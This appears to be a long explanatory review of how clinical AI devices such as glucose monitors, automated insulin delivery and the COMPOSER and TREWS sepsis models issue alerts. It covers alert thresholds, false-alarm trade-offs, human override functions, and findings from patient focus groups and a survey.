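# Alerts and override functions in clinical AI devices: what makes a warning safe to act on

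## How a clinical AI device warns its user, and what can go wrong

An AI-enabled medical device is a regulated device or piece of software whose output depends on a trained model. Many of these devices are designed to produce alerts, which are messages that draw attention to something, such as a falling glucose level, a patient who may be developing a dangerous infection, or a sensor that has stopped working. An alarm, in the narrower sense, is an audible alert that requires immediate action. An alert helps a patient only if someone receives it, judges it and acts on it, and the design of the device affects each of these steps.

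Robinson, Liday and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 41 people with diabetes and six professionals who treat it, in Alaska, Idaho and Virginia, what would make clinical AI devices safe to use. Their suggestions concerned alerts, input controls, override functions, reporting and the information that manufacturers supply. These suggestions do not establish whether the five features make a warning safer to act on.

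### Two devices

The first example is the continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a worn sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes and can send alerts. Automated insulin delivery (AID) combines a CGM with an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose. According to *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024), the algorithm changes the insulin flow every 5 to 10 minutes over Bluetooth, and every commercial system then on sale still needed its wearer to announce meals.

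Automated insulin delivery (AID) is only partly an AI technology. Its algorithms come from control engineering. Some correct for the gap between actual and target glucose, while others forecast glucose and choose a dose based on the forecast. Several systems adapt to the wearer over time, but Control-IQ, a widely known American system, works from pre-programmed insulin rates and has no adaptive learning.

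The hospital example is an alert for sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the patient's own organs and for which early treatment matters. Sepsis alerts are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts or recommendations, usually inside the electronic record. COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, has run in two emergency departments at UC San Diego since December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in enough detail to follow a warning from start to finish. A second system, TREWS, came out of Johns Hopkins University. Bayesian Health (2026), the company that sells it, announced in May 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. The company says this was the first such clearance for a continuous AI sepsis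 monitor.

### The steps of a warning

A clinical AI device first collects data. An AID system uses sensor readings and what the wearer enters about food. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists the ways the food entries can go wrong: the wearer forgets to announce a meal, misjudges its carbohydrate content, or eats something other than what they announced. Every hour, COMPOSER takes vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current drugs from the hospital record.

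An input control can help here. It is a limit, check or confirmation on the data that a person or sensor gives the device, and it can include refusing to produce an output from unsuitable data. Robinson's participants had simple versions in mind, such as restrictions on what a data field will accept and a confirmation before an order goes through. COMPOSER, the software described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), has a more elaborate one. It first compares a patient's data with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the data do not resemble the stored examples closely enough, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. Across more than six million prediction windows, it rejected roughly 20% of those from patients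 without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it, and it produced 77 to 85% fewer false alarms than baseline models. The drawback looks small, since few patients with sepsis had all their windows rejected. But the developers concede that it is not obvious how a clinician should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score.

Next, the model turns the data into a number. In COMPOSER, this is the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. In an AID system, the main output is a dose, which the pump delivers whether or not anyone is notified.

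The device then compares the number with its alert threshold, the measured value or risk score at which it sends an alert. The San Diego team set COMPOSER's threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier testing at that setting, the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, was 20.1%, so about four alerts in five were false. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that the TREWS team made the version at one community hospital also wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, because clinicians wanted something they could verify at the bedside. Waiting reduces the early warning that people want from a prediction. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* puts TREWS's lead at up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects sepsis, but a version that waits for organ dysfunction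 may give less.

COMPOSER writes its score into the patient's record, and the alert appears, with the model's main reasons, only when a nurse opens that chart. The team chose nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. But if no nurse opens the chart, nobody sees the alert, even when the score is high. AID wearers tend to have the opposite problem of too many alerts. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, point out that one glucose excursion can set off the pump, a phone, a separate receiver and a watch, and the wearer has to silence each one. AID systems also send alerts about their own status, for instance when the algorithm cannot safely work out a dose or when the system switches from automated to manual operation.

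When COMPOSER raises an alert, it offers the nurse three answers: no infection suspected, treatment or work-up already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". Each answer also mutes the alert for that patient, the first for 8 hours and the other two for 12, so a mistaken "no infection suspected" silences it for a working shift. In the first five months the system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses left only 5.9% unanswered, and more than half the time they chose to notify the physician. Someone wearing a device at home has no such menu and responds by eating, taking a dose, waiting or doing nothing.

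The last step is recording what happened, and most warnings are lost track of at this point. The San Diego team logs each answer, checks sensitivity and PPV every two weeks, and monitors the typical value of every input for drift. Most AID systems upload their data automatically. Neither arrangement may capture what a user knows about an alert that was wrong or never came. Users therefore need a reporting channel, a way to tell the manufacturer, hospital or regulator that a device failed or misled them. TREWS had a feedback button for questions about its behaviour.

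Labelling is all the information the manufacturer supplies with a device: intended use, instructions, warnings, limits and performance. It doesn't belong to any single step, but it can prepare users before the first alert by explaining what an alert means and what to do about it. Participants in Robinson's study complained about alerts that arrived as codes, and they wanted to know whether the manufacturer had tested the device on people like them.

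### Two meanings of "override"

An override function is any means by which a user sets aside what the device recommends or does, but the term often causes confusion in this literature. In hospital research it nearly always means an alert override, in which a clinician dismisses an alert or rejects a recommendation and proceeds. A TREWS user can confirm that the patient has sepsis, pause the alert until more information arrives, or override the alert by dismissing it. Designers can make overriding harder or easier. A soft stop lets the clinician proceed after confirming the action or giving a reason, while a hard stop blocks the action.

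People who wear a device use "override" to mean manual override, which is taking control from a device that acts by itself. Robinson's participants mentioned overrides alongside function lockdowns and system-down alerts when they talked about recognising and surviving a life-threatening situation. A high rate of alert overrides may mean that clinicians are ignoring good warnings or sensibly dismissing bad ones, but a manual override that does not work is a hazard however often it is used.

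*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* calls for a wearer to be able to stop automated control safely for at least 15 minutes, and for it to be very clear whether the automation is running. The second requirement deserves as much attention as the first, because the device often returns control to the wearer without being asked. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, a crossover trial of two insulins in an early automated insulin delivery system, counted 1,194 exits from automated mode across both insulins. Wearers chose 180 of them, by switching the mode off or suspending the pump. The device forced 697, because glucose had stayed too high or because the algorithm had run too long at its upper or lower delivery limit. The remaining 317 had no identified cause. The 670G is an old design and its successor is much easier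 to live with, so these proportions should not be applied to current systems, but a wearer may still need to take over at a time they did not choose.

### Four ways to fail

The failure hospital researchers discuss most is staff ignoring a true alert. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after receiving many that were false, repeated or useless. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary of October 2026, cites one large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a widely sold sepsis model in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model. Some unacknowledged alerts are false, though, and staff do not always act on the ones they acknowledge.

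When a user obeys a false alert, the harm comes from unnecessary treatment, such as antibiotics for a patient without sepsis or sugar for a wearer whose glucose sensor read low because he was lying on it. The cause is often overreliance, also called automation bias, which means following a device's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Users can also overreact to a true alert. In Everett's survey, 32% of respondents said they often or always overcorrect low glucose after an alert.

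Sometimes the user never sees an alert because the sensor loses its connection, the chart stays closed, the score stays below the threshold, or the server is down. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University Hospital, had 99.34% uptime over a six-month pilot, which means it was unavailable for about 29 hours.

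The remaining failure is that the user doesn't regain control in time, which happens mainly with devices that deliver treatment themselves. A sepsis alert gives no drugs, so the nearest hospital equivalent is a hard stop that delays an order the patient needs. With automated insulin delivery (AID), the danger is direct, and safety limits can add to it. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* describes how caps on automated dosing, meant to prevent an overdose, leave some wearers with high glucose during illness or after a fatty meal. They then give themselves correction doses by hand and risk driving their glucose too low.

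Reducing alert fatigue can increase overreliance, and reducing overreliance can increase fatigue. If a hospital raises its alert threshold to spare nurses false alerts, the remaining alerts are more often true, so nurses have better reason to trust them and their response should improve. But nurses may also place more trust in the occasional false alert and in the absence of an alert. Shashikumar and colleagues describe how a patient without obvious signs of sepsis has few test results on file, the missing data produce a low score, and the low score creates false confidence. If the hospital tries to reduce overreliance by adding a second warning or requiring users to give a reason, it adds interruptions for people who already have too many. One physician told Henry's team that some colleagues "stop assessing" once they have a tool's instructions, while others in the same interviews remembered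 the previous sepsis alert mainly as an irritation. The size of each effect, and which users it applies to, has to be measured.

### What the evidence can bear

Much of the research on alerts does not concern machine learning. A large part covers drug-interaction alerts, which typically compare a new prescription with a list of known bad combinations, and another part covers glucose devices with fixed thresholds or fixed control algorithms. The findings about how people respond to alerts apply reasonably well to AI devices. A nurse interrupted for the twentieth time in a shift is unlikely to care whether a rule or a neural network produced the alert. Henry and colleagues found that most TREWS users could not say how its logic differed from that of the older rule-based alert, and some thought it also just checked values against set limits. The findings about accuracy do not apply to AI devices,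 and this research does not cover faults peculiar to trained models, such as performance that declines when the patient population changes. Users did notice that TREWS was more reliable than the older alert, so people may also respond differently when alerts improve.

The kinds of study also differ in what they can establish. Interviews reveal reasons, vocabulary and hazards that no log would contain, including the second meaning of "override". They cannot show how common a view is, and Henry's 20 clinicians all worked at one hospital where the system had been well received. Surveys provide counts, but only of what people remember and are willing to report. Everett and colleagues invited 5,650 adults with type 1 diabetes, 1,026 answered, and nobody checked the answers about alarm frequency against the devices.

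Experiments are the best way to tell justified trust from overreliance, because the researcher knows the right answer and can assign good or bad advice at random. Most such experiments use written or simulated cases, where no patient is at risk. Randomised trials on real wards are scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care measured clinical outcomes, and only one of those three was randomised.

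Deployment records show what users clicked and when, but not why, or whether the nurse who chose "will notify MD immediately" did so. It is even harder to judge patient outcomes from these records. After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model without it. That is encouraging, but the comparison is with earlier patients, and the improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues also did not examine how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so their results would not show cases where staff acted on a false alert.

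Incident reports are the best source on rare and serious failures because they can set out the sequence of events in a single case. They cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many devices ran without trouble over the same period. Studies of documents such as labels and regulatory summaries can establish exactly what a manufacturer disclosed and left out, but not whether anyone read it or would have acted differently after reading it.

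## How an alert threshold trades missed events for false alarms

A device that compares a risk score or a glucose reading with a threshold will miss some patients who have the condition and send alerts for some who do not. Lowering the threshold on a sepsis score reduces the misses and increases the false alerts, and raising it does the opposite. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues distinguish the threshold from the device's ability to tell patients with the condition from those without it. Improving that ability takes better sensors or a better model, whereas anyone with access to the settings can move the threshold.

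Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who set off an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without it who do not. Both stay stable as long as the device and the kind of patient stay the same, which is why developers usually publish them. But a nurse with an alert on her screen needs to know how likely it is that this alert is true. That is the PPV, and it also depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

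PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all patients who get a true alert. The bottom line is the share who get any alert.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) have the condition. The hospital can run the same software at a sensitive setting or a strict one.

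| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| Missed patients | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 20 |
| PPV | 14% | 38% |

Even at the strict setting, most alerts are false, because patients without the condition outnumber those with it by 49 to 1. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV. PPV depends on prevalence as much as on the software. If 10% of the patients had the condition, the sensitive setting would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, a PPV of 47%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the PPV would be about 4%. A hospital that extends an alert from intensive care to its general wards should therefore expect a larger share of false alerts, even if sensitivity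 and specificity stay the same.

The strict setting can help more sick patients even though it finds 12 of them and the sensitive setting finds 16, because an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose staff act on 30% of alerts at the sensitive setting, where six in seven are false, and on 85% at the strict setting. They then reach about 5 sick patients at the sensitive setting (30% of 16) and about 10 at the strict one (85% of 12). They also act on fewer false alerts at the strict setting, about 17 instead of 29.

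The result depends on those assumed response rates. The sensitive setting reaches more sick patients whenever its response rate is more than three-quarters of the strict setting's rate, because 12 is three-quarters of 16. If staff act on 85% of alerts at the strict setting, the sensitive setting reaches more patients once they act on more than about 64% of its alerts. If they act on 30% of alerts at the sensitive setting, it reaches more patients only when the strict setting's rate is below 40%. A low PPV does not always lead to a low response rate. The San Diego nurses answered nearly all of COMPOSER's alerts, although most were probably false.

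The example also assumes that staff respond to true and false alerts at the same rate. A nurse who can glance at the patient may skip mostly false alerts, in which case the sensitive setting performs better than calculated.

### Setting a threshold by what each error costs

Decision analysis gives a way to choose a threshold if someone can say how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the condition. Let *B* be the benefit of a true alert, compared with no alert for the same patient, and *C* the cost of a false one. An alert brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. It is worth sending when the benefit is larger:

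*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a true alert does 19 times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The rule comes from work on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not. In the alert example, *B*/*H* is 19.

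This threshold applies to the weakest alert the device should send, while the PPV is an average over all alerts. Confusing the two can make a setting look better than it is. In the worked example, moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one adds 4 true alerts and about 78 false ones. Only 5% of the added alerts are true, although the PPV at the sensitive setting is 14%. If staff acted on every alert, the change would be worth making only if *B* were at least about 20 times *C*.

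The size of *C* depends on what the alert prompts staff to do. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for a physician who can also order a test. The physician should do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. An alert that prompts a nurse to examine a patient is a request for a test, so it can reasonably go out at a much lower probability than one that prompts antibiotics.

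Designers often set thresholds as if *C* were close to zero. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the fail-safe approach, in which a system sounds an alarm at the slightest deviation so that it misses as few critical events as possible. If a false alert makes a nurse slower to answer a later, true one, part of the harm falls on a different patient. *C* should include that harm, but this approach leaves it out. The rule also needs *p* to be an accurate probability, because a model that overstates risk will send too many alerts at any threshold calculated this way.

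A parent at night and a ward nurse can put different values into the same formula and both be right. The parent of a small child with diabetes is watching one person, who is asleep and may not recognise or report a low. If the parent sleeps through it, perhaps nobody else will notice, so *B* is very large. A false alarm means a broken night and a finger-prick test. If the parent judges *B* to be 50 times *C*, the threshold is about 2%. The nurse gains less from an alert because she will see each of her patients during the shift anyway, and each false alert takes time from other patients. If *B* is 9 times *C*, her threshold is 10%. These ratios are invented, but Djulbegovic and colleagues include the same idea in their model, as a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harm of treatment. In their model, someone who counts that harm double has a threshold twice as high.

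People may not be able to find the alert threshold that suits them. In their first experiment, Botzer and colleagues gave 72 engineering students a simulated factory task in which a red or green signal marked each product as faulty or intact, and let them set the threshold for the signal. All the students knew how common faults were and what each error cost. One group also saw the sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and another saw the predictive values. All three groups chose poor settings, though the students who saw predictive values came closest to the best one. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

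Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, give two reasons why users find it hard to choose a threshold. People react strongly to false alarms, and they struggle to collect the information that a good choice requires. With a glucose monitor, for example, a parent remembers being woken by a false alarm, but severe lows are rarer, so it would take a long time to learn from experience whether a setting catches them. Showing users the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) at each setting should help, but this value depends on how often the particular wearer goes low, so a manufacturer cannot provide one figure that applies to everyone.

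### Compliance and reliance

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) ran the best-known experiment on false alarms and response rates, reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

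Matching the response rate to the PPV wastes information, even though it feels sensible. Botzer and colleagues give a rule, due to Joachim Meyer, for a person who has only the alert to go on: respond if the PPV is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). This has the same form as the rule for the device. If all the alerts look alike, the person following it answers all of them or none. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both errors are equally bad. A person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, but answering a random 75% of them lowers this to 62.5%, because the person skips some true alarms and still answers some false ones.

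If ward staff matched their response rate exactly to the alerts' reliability, they would act on about 2 of the 16 true alerts at the sensitive setting in the worked example and on 4 or 5 of the 12 at the strict one. This goes beyond what Bliss and colleagues tested, since they used no alarms less than 25% reliable and their students had no patients to look at. Not every experiment shows the pattern, either. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not the system was reliable.

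A warning system also affects what people do when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert arrives, from reliance, which is not acting when there is no alert. Earlier work had tended to treat them as the same response. A nurse who goes to the bedside because of a sepsis alert is complying, and one who leaves a patient alone because there has been no alert is relying. In principle, compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. More false alarms should then make people respond to fewer alerts without changing how much they trust silence.

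In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge for failures. One group had no automated aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect. In the third group, silence always meant there was no failure, so students had no reason to check the gauge without an alarm. They seem to have checked it anyway, because their tracking during silent periods was worse than that of students with the perfect aid. They were also worse at telling real failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

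The false-alarm group still reported a failure after 93% of the true alarms, but after only 35% of the false ones, because they could read the gauge for themselves. People can therefore have a low overall response rate and still respond fairly well to true alerts. Checking the gauge took attention from the other task, which on a ward would be other patients. The experiment had about eight students in each group, so it is better evidence that false alarms affect both responses than of how large the effects are.

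A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that the positive predictive value influenced both compliance and reliance, while the negative predictive value influenced only reliance. Designers may still have reason to prefer false alarms to misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, and concludes that miss-prone systems are worse for performance. Lower reliance is also useful in medicine, because a nurse who doesn't take the absence of an alert as reassurance may find a patient the model missed.

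### Graded, predictive, delayed and snoozed alerts

With a single threshold, a borderline score triggers the same alert as an extreme one. Graded alerts use several levels, with a quiet message for moderate risk and a loud one for high risk. This works if the higher-level alerts are more often correct. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that flags unusual treatment decisions in hospital records, such as a drug that similar patients rarely received. Fifteen critical-care experts judged a sample of its 222 alerts. The share they found useful ranged from 25% to 66% depending on the type of alert, and was highest for the strongest outliers.

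Glucose monitors also use graded alarms. According to the FDA's summary for the FreeStyle Libre 3, a glucose sensor made by Abbott, the wearer can turn off the ordinary low, high and signal-loss alarms but not the urgent low alarm, which sounds even when the phone is in Do Not Disturb mode. But users of graded alarms must learn what each level means, and they may come to ignore the lowest. If the lower-level alarms are mostly false, they can leave users with less attention for the most urgent one.

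Predictive alerts go off when glucose is forecast to cross the threshold, before it does. A related type responds to how fast glucose is changing. Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit of Continuous Glucose*, a review of research on children, cite a study in which adding a predictive alert reduced the time users spent with low glucose, whatever low limit they had chosen. But earlier warnings are more likely to be false. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts and Their Impact*, a driving study, explains that the earlier a warning comes, the more likely the threat is to disappear by itself.

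Predictive alerts are also hard to score. If a wearer eats after the alert and their glucose never goes low, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the cost-based formula counts outcomes twice when the condition is defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. In that case, they would treat when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. If a treatment's harm is equivalent to a 2% chance of the event and it prevents half of all events, the threshold is 4%.

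A delay rule holds back an alert until the signal has lasted for some time, which removes brief errors. Giza and colleagues describe an analysis in which alarms for a narrower glucose target would have sounded 22 to 41% more often than alarms for the usual range. Requiring three consecutive readings beyond the limit, and three back inside it, reduced the increase. With a reading every five minutes, waiting for the third delays the alarm by ten minutes, during which glucose falling at 2 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) a minute drops another 20 mg/dL. Hauskrecht's system waited longer. It divided each record into days and sent an alert only if a decision still looked unusual at the next morning's update, which may be too late for a dangerous drug order. The TREWS version that waited for organ dysfunction also lost early warning.

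Snoozing silences repeat alerts after the user has responded to the first one, so it reduces interruptions without making the device less sensitive at the start of an episode. But the user may not be warned if the patient gets worse during the snooze. For example, a parent who snoozes a low-glucose alarm after giving juice still needs to know if the juice was not enough. COMPOSER's long mutes carry the same risk. Limiting the snooze to one grade of alert reduces the risk because a more urgent alert can still get through.

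### How glucose alert limits work

On a CGM, the low alert sounds when the reading falls below a limit, so raising the limit makes the device more sensitive. Abbott sets the FreeStyle Libre 3's low alarm at 70 mg/dL and lets the wearer choose anything from 60 to 100. Moving the limit from 70 to 80 gives the wearer ten more minutes to eat something if glucose is falling steadily by 1 mg/dL a minute, or five more if it is falling by 2.

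The extra alarms come from glucose that dips to 75 mg/dL and levels off on its own. The sensor reading was right and did cross the limit, but the wearer had no low to treat, so these alarms have much the same drawback as false alerts. Krakauer, Travassos and colleagues (2025), in *Glucose alarms approach with flash glucose monitoring system*, estimate that most people have one or two events below 70 mg/dL a day, and so would get one or two low alarms at that limit. The number changes as the limit moves. They suggest limits of 70 to 90 for children under six and frail older people, 70 to 80 for everyone else, and a higher limit at night for people who often go low in their sleep.

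Clinicians disagree about where to set glucose alarm limits. Giza and colleagues report that some advise extreme limits to avoid nuisance alarms, while others teach patients to set the low limit fairly high to catch more lows. Krakauer and colleagues would first look for the cause of repeated alarms. If glucose drops at the same time each afternoon, lowering the limit stops the alarms but not the lows, while adjusting the insulin dose stops both.

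The review by Krakauer's team also includes evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of low-glucose alarms. In one study, 108 people with type 1 diabetes who feared lows or were prone to them switched from a sensor without alarms to one with adjustable low alarms. After 12 weeks, their time below 70 mg/dL had fallen from 4.5% to 2.3%, and their time below 54 mg/dL from 1.4% to 0.3%. The study compared the same people before and after the switch, so the alarms may not explain the whole drop. A survey of 873 users at a single point in time linked low alarms to less time below the target range but also to less time within it. Eating too much in response to alarms could explain this, but so could other differences between people who use alarms and people who don't.

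Unlike low alerts, high alerts become more frequent when the limit is lowered. An alert set near the wearer's usual glucose level after eating will sound at every meal. Fast-acting insulin takes 30 to 60 minutes to begin lowering glucose and works for about four hours, so a wearer who takes another dose at each alert can have several doses acting at once and end up with low glucose. Krakauer and colleagues advise against setting alerts at normal post-meal levels and recommend checking glucose again two hours after a correction dose.

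At night, a low-glucose alarm can also be false because of pressure on the sensor. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, and when a sleeper lies on it, glucose around the tip drops. The monitor then shows a low reading although blood glucose may be normal. A higher limit makes these false alarms more common, since pressure that lowers a reading from 100 to 78 would set off an alarm at 80 but not at 70. People who have good reasons to raise their limit at night are therefore doing so when this error is most likely. Waiting for three consecutive low readings helps if the sleeper soon rolls over, but not if they lie on the sensor for half an hour. A finger-prick test can show whether blood glucose is actually low, but it means waking up fully. A parent who gives sugar without testing may push a normal glucose level too high for the rest of the night.

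## What patients and caregivers say: focus groups, interviews and a survey

A wearer may not understand a true alert, or may understand it and do too much in response. Sensitivity and PPV do not measure either problem, so researchers have asked wearers, their parents and the professionals who look after them about alerts.

### What Robinson's participants asked for

Robinson and colleagues ran nine focus groups and three individual interviews with patients between August and October 2022. The interviews were for teenagers, whose after-school commitments clashed with the group sessions. Of the 41 patients, 24 had type 2 diabetes and 17 had type 1. Their median age was 48, and 33 of them already used advanced technology. Thirteen were Black and seven were Alaska Native or American Indian. The study also included three pharmacists or diabetes educators, two primary care providers and a diabetologist.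 The team described specific devices, explained how each one used AI, and asked what people would need to know to use it safely. Although some answers come from long experience of wearing a device, others may be based only on the team's description.

Patients had four main safety concerns. They wanted to understand alerts and warnings. They wanted to recognise a life-threatening situation and respond fast, mentioning device overrides, function lockdowns and system-down alerts. They wanted to know immediately if parts of a system lost contact, for example if the CGM disconnected from the insulin pump. They also wanted input controls to guard against their own mistakes.

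Patients complained that there were too many alerts and that some arrived as codes. They worried about whether the manufacturer or clinic had told them what to do next, and they wanted a way to stop an alert once they had dealt with the problem. A manufacturer can replace a code with a sentence fairly easily. Repeated alerts are harder to fix, because glucose stays low for a while after someone drinks juice, and the device cannot distinguish a wearer who has treated the low glucose from one who has only pressed a button. The device could ask whether the wearer has eaten and then pause the alert long enough for the juice to work, but that gives the wearer one more message to answer.

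The professionals wanted patients to receive a limited number of clear, clinically important alerts and to learn what to do about each. Patients also thought they received too many alerts, yet they wanted immediate notice of lost connections, which would add more. Because some connections return by themselves within minutes, a device could wait before reporting a loss, but this would lengthen the gap in monitoring when the connection does not return. The magazine Diabetes Voice argues for separating urgent warnings from routine information, which would ease the conflict, but someone would still have to decide which lost connections are urgent. Even when a device sends a notice, the wearer may miss it because of smartphone settings, a problem the FDA has warned about.

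For devices that control insulin delivery directly, participants wanted live help from a person at any hour. They also recommended safety features that remind patients of their clinicians and the emergency services, or connect patients to them directly. A helpline would be useful to someone who gets an unexplained code at night, but less so to someone who has not noticed a problem or whose glucose is already too low for them to think clearly.

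Several patients and professionals suggested staged access, in which a wearer must show a minimum level of knowledge before the device enables certain functions. They suggested this because patients found the amount of information at the start overwhelming, and their real questions came up over the following weeks of daily use. Staging would suit optional features such as custom alert limits, but it would be dangerous for a manual override, because a new wearer may need to stop the pump on the first night. Robinson and colleagues do not define "function lockdowns", which could mean that the device stops itself when something goes wrong or that it stops the wearer from doing something risky. A lockdown that blocks the wearer could also make an emergency more dangerous.

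Participants' trust in a device depended heavily on their trust in the clinician who recommended it. That is a weak basis for trust, because the same article argues that most health professionals may not know all the available devices well enough to help patients troubleshoot them. Some patients and professionals worried about blind trust, and participants wanted to be able to double-check readings and question the device's results with their care team.

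The FDA funded this research, and Robinson and colleagues hoped the findings would inform its decisions about AI devices. But the article does not report how many people raised each concern. The participants volunteered, and four-fifths already used advanced technology, so the findings include few views from people who avoid such devices. Nobody tested whether the requested features would lead to safer behaviour. The results also may not apply to other conditions. A person with diabetes can check a low reading with a finger-prick and treat it with sugar, but someone whose heart monitor reports an irregular rhythm usually has no second test or immediate treatment at home, and may most need to know whom to call.

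### How often wearers ignore their alerts

Everett and colleagues surveyed adults with type 1 diabetes who attended one academic health system in Los Angeles between August 2024 and March 2025. After removing duplicates, incomplete answers and people who did not qualify, the team had 838 respondents. Of these, 244 used a CGM alone, 79 used a CGM with a pump that they controlled mostly by hand, and 515 used AID. The percentages below show how often people reported each problem and are calculated from the number who gave each answer. The last column compares AID users with people using a CGM alone, adjusted for age, gender and years with diabetes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

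| | CGM only | CGM and manual pump | AID | Adjusted odds ratio, AID against CGM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts several times a day | 32% | 35% | 49% | 1.98 (1.48–2.65) |
| Alerts often or always annoying | 29% | 37% | 40% | 1.65 (1.23–2.19) |
| Often or always ignores alerts | 20% | 28% | 36% | 1.86 (1.40–2.47) |
| Often or always overcorrects lows | 26% | 33% | 34% | 1.61 (1.20–2.15) |
| Often or always overcorrects highs | 20% | 13% | 17% | 0.85 (0.63–1.15) |

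The share of AID users who had frequent alerts was about one and a half times that of CGM-only users, 49% against 32%. The odds ratio is larger, at 1.98, because odds compare people who gave an answer with people who did not. The odds were 252 to 263 (0.96) among AID users and 79 to 165 (0.48) among CGM-only users, which gives a ratio of 2. The adjusted ratios also use all five possible answers to each question, whereas the percentages use only the top one or two. If the confidence interval includes 1, as it does for overcorrecting highs, the survey shows no clear difference.

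AID users reported more alerts, more annoyance and more ignoring of alerts. Some of the extra alerts come from the pump, which a person with only a CGM doesn't have. The pump can warn of a blockage in the insulin flow, a problem at the infusion site or an empty reservoir. The questions covered alarms and alerts in general, so AID users may have had more alerts in total without having more glucose alerts.

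AID users may also have differed from the others before they got the system. Nobody assigned the devices at random, and people who struggled with frequent lows may have been keener to get automated delivery. Adjusting for three characteristics cannot remove that kind of difference. Everett and colleagues counted people as AID users only if they used the automation at least five days a week, so someone who owned an AID system but used the automation less often went into the manual-pump group. With only 79 people in that group, moderate differences were easy to miss. Its only clear difference from the CGM-only group was that alerts drew more unwanted attention.

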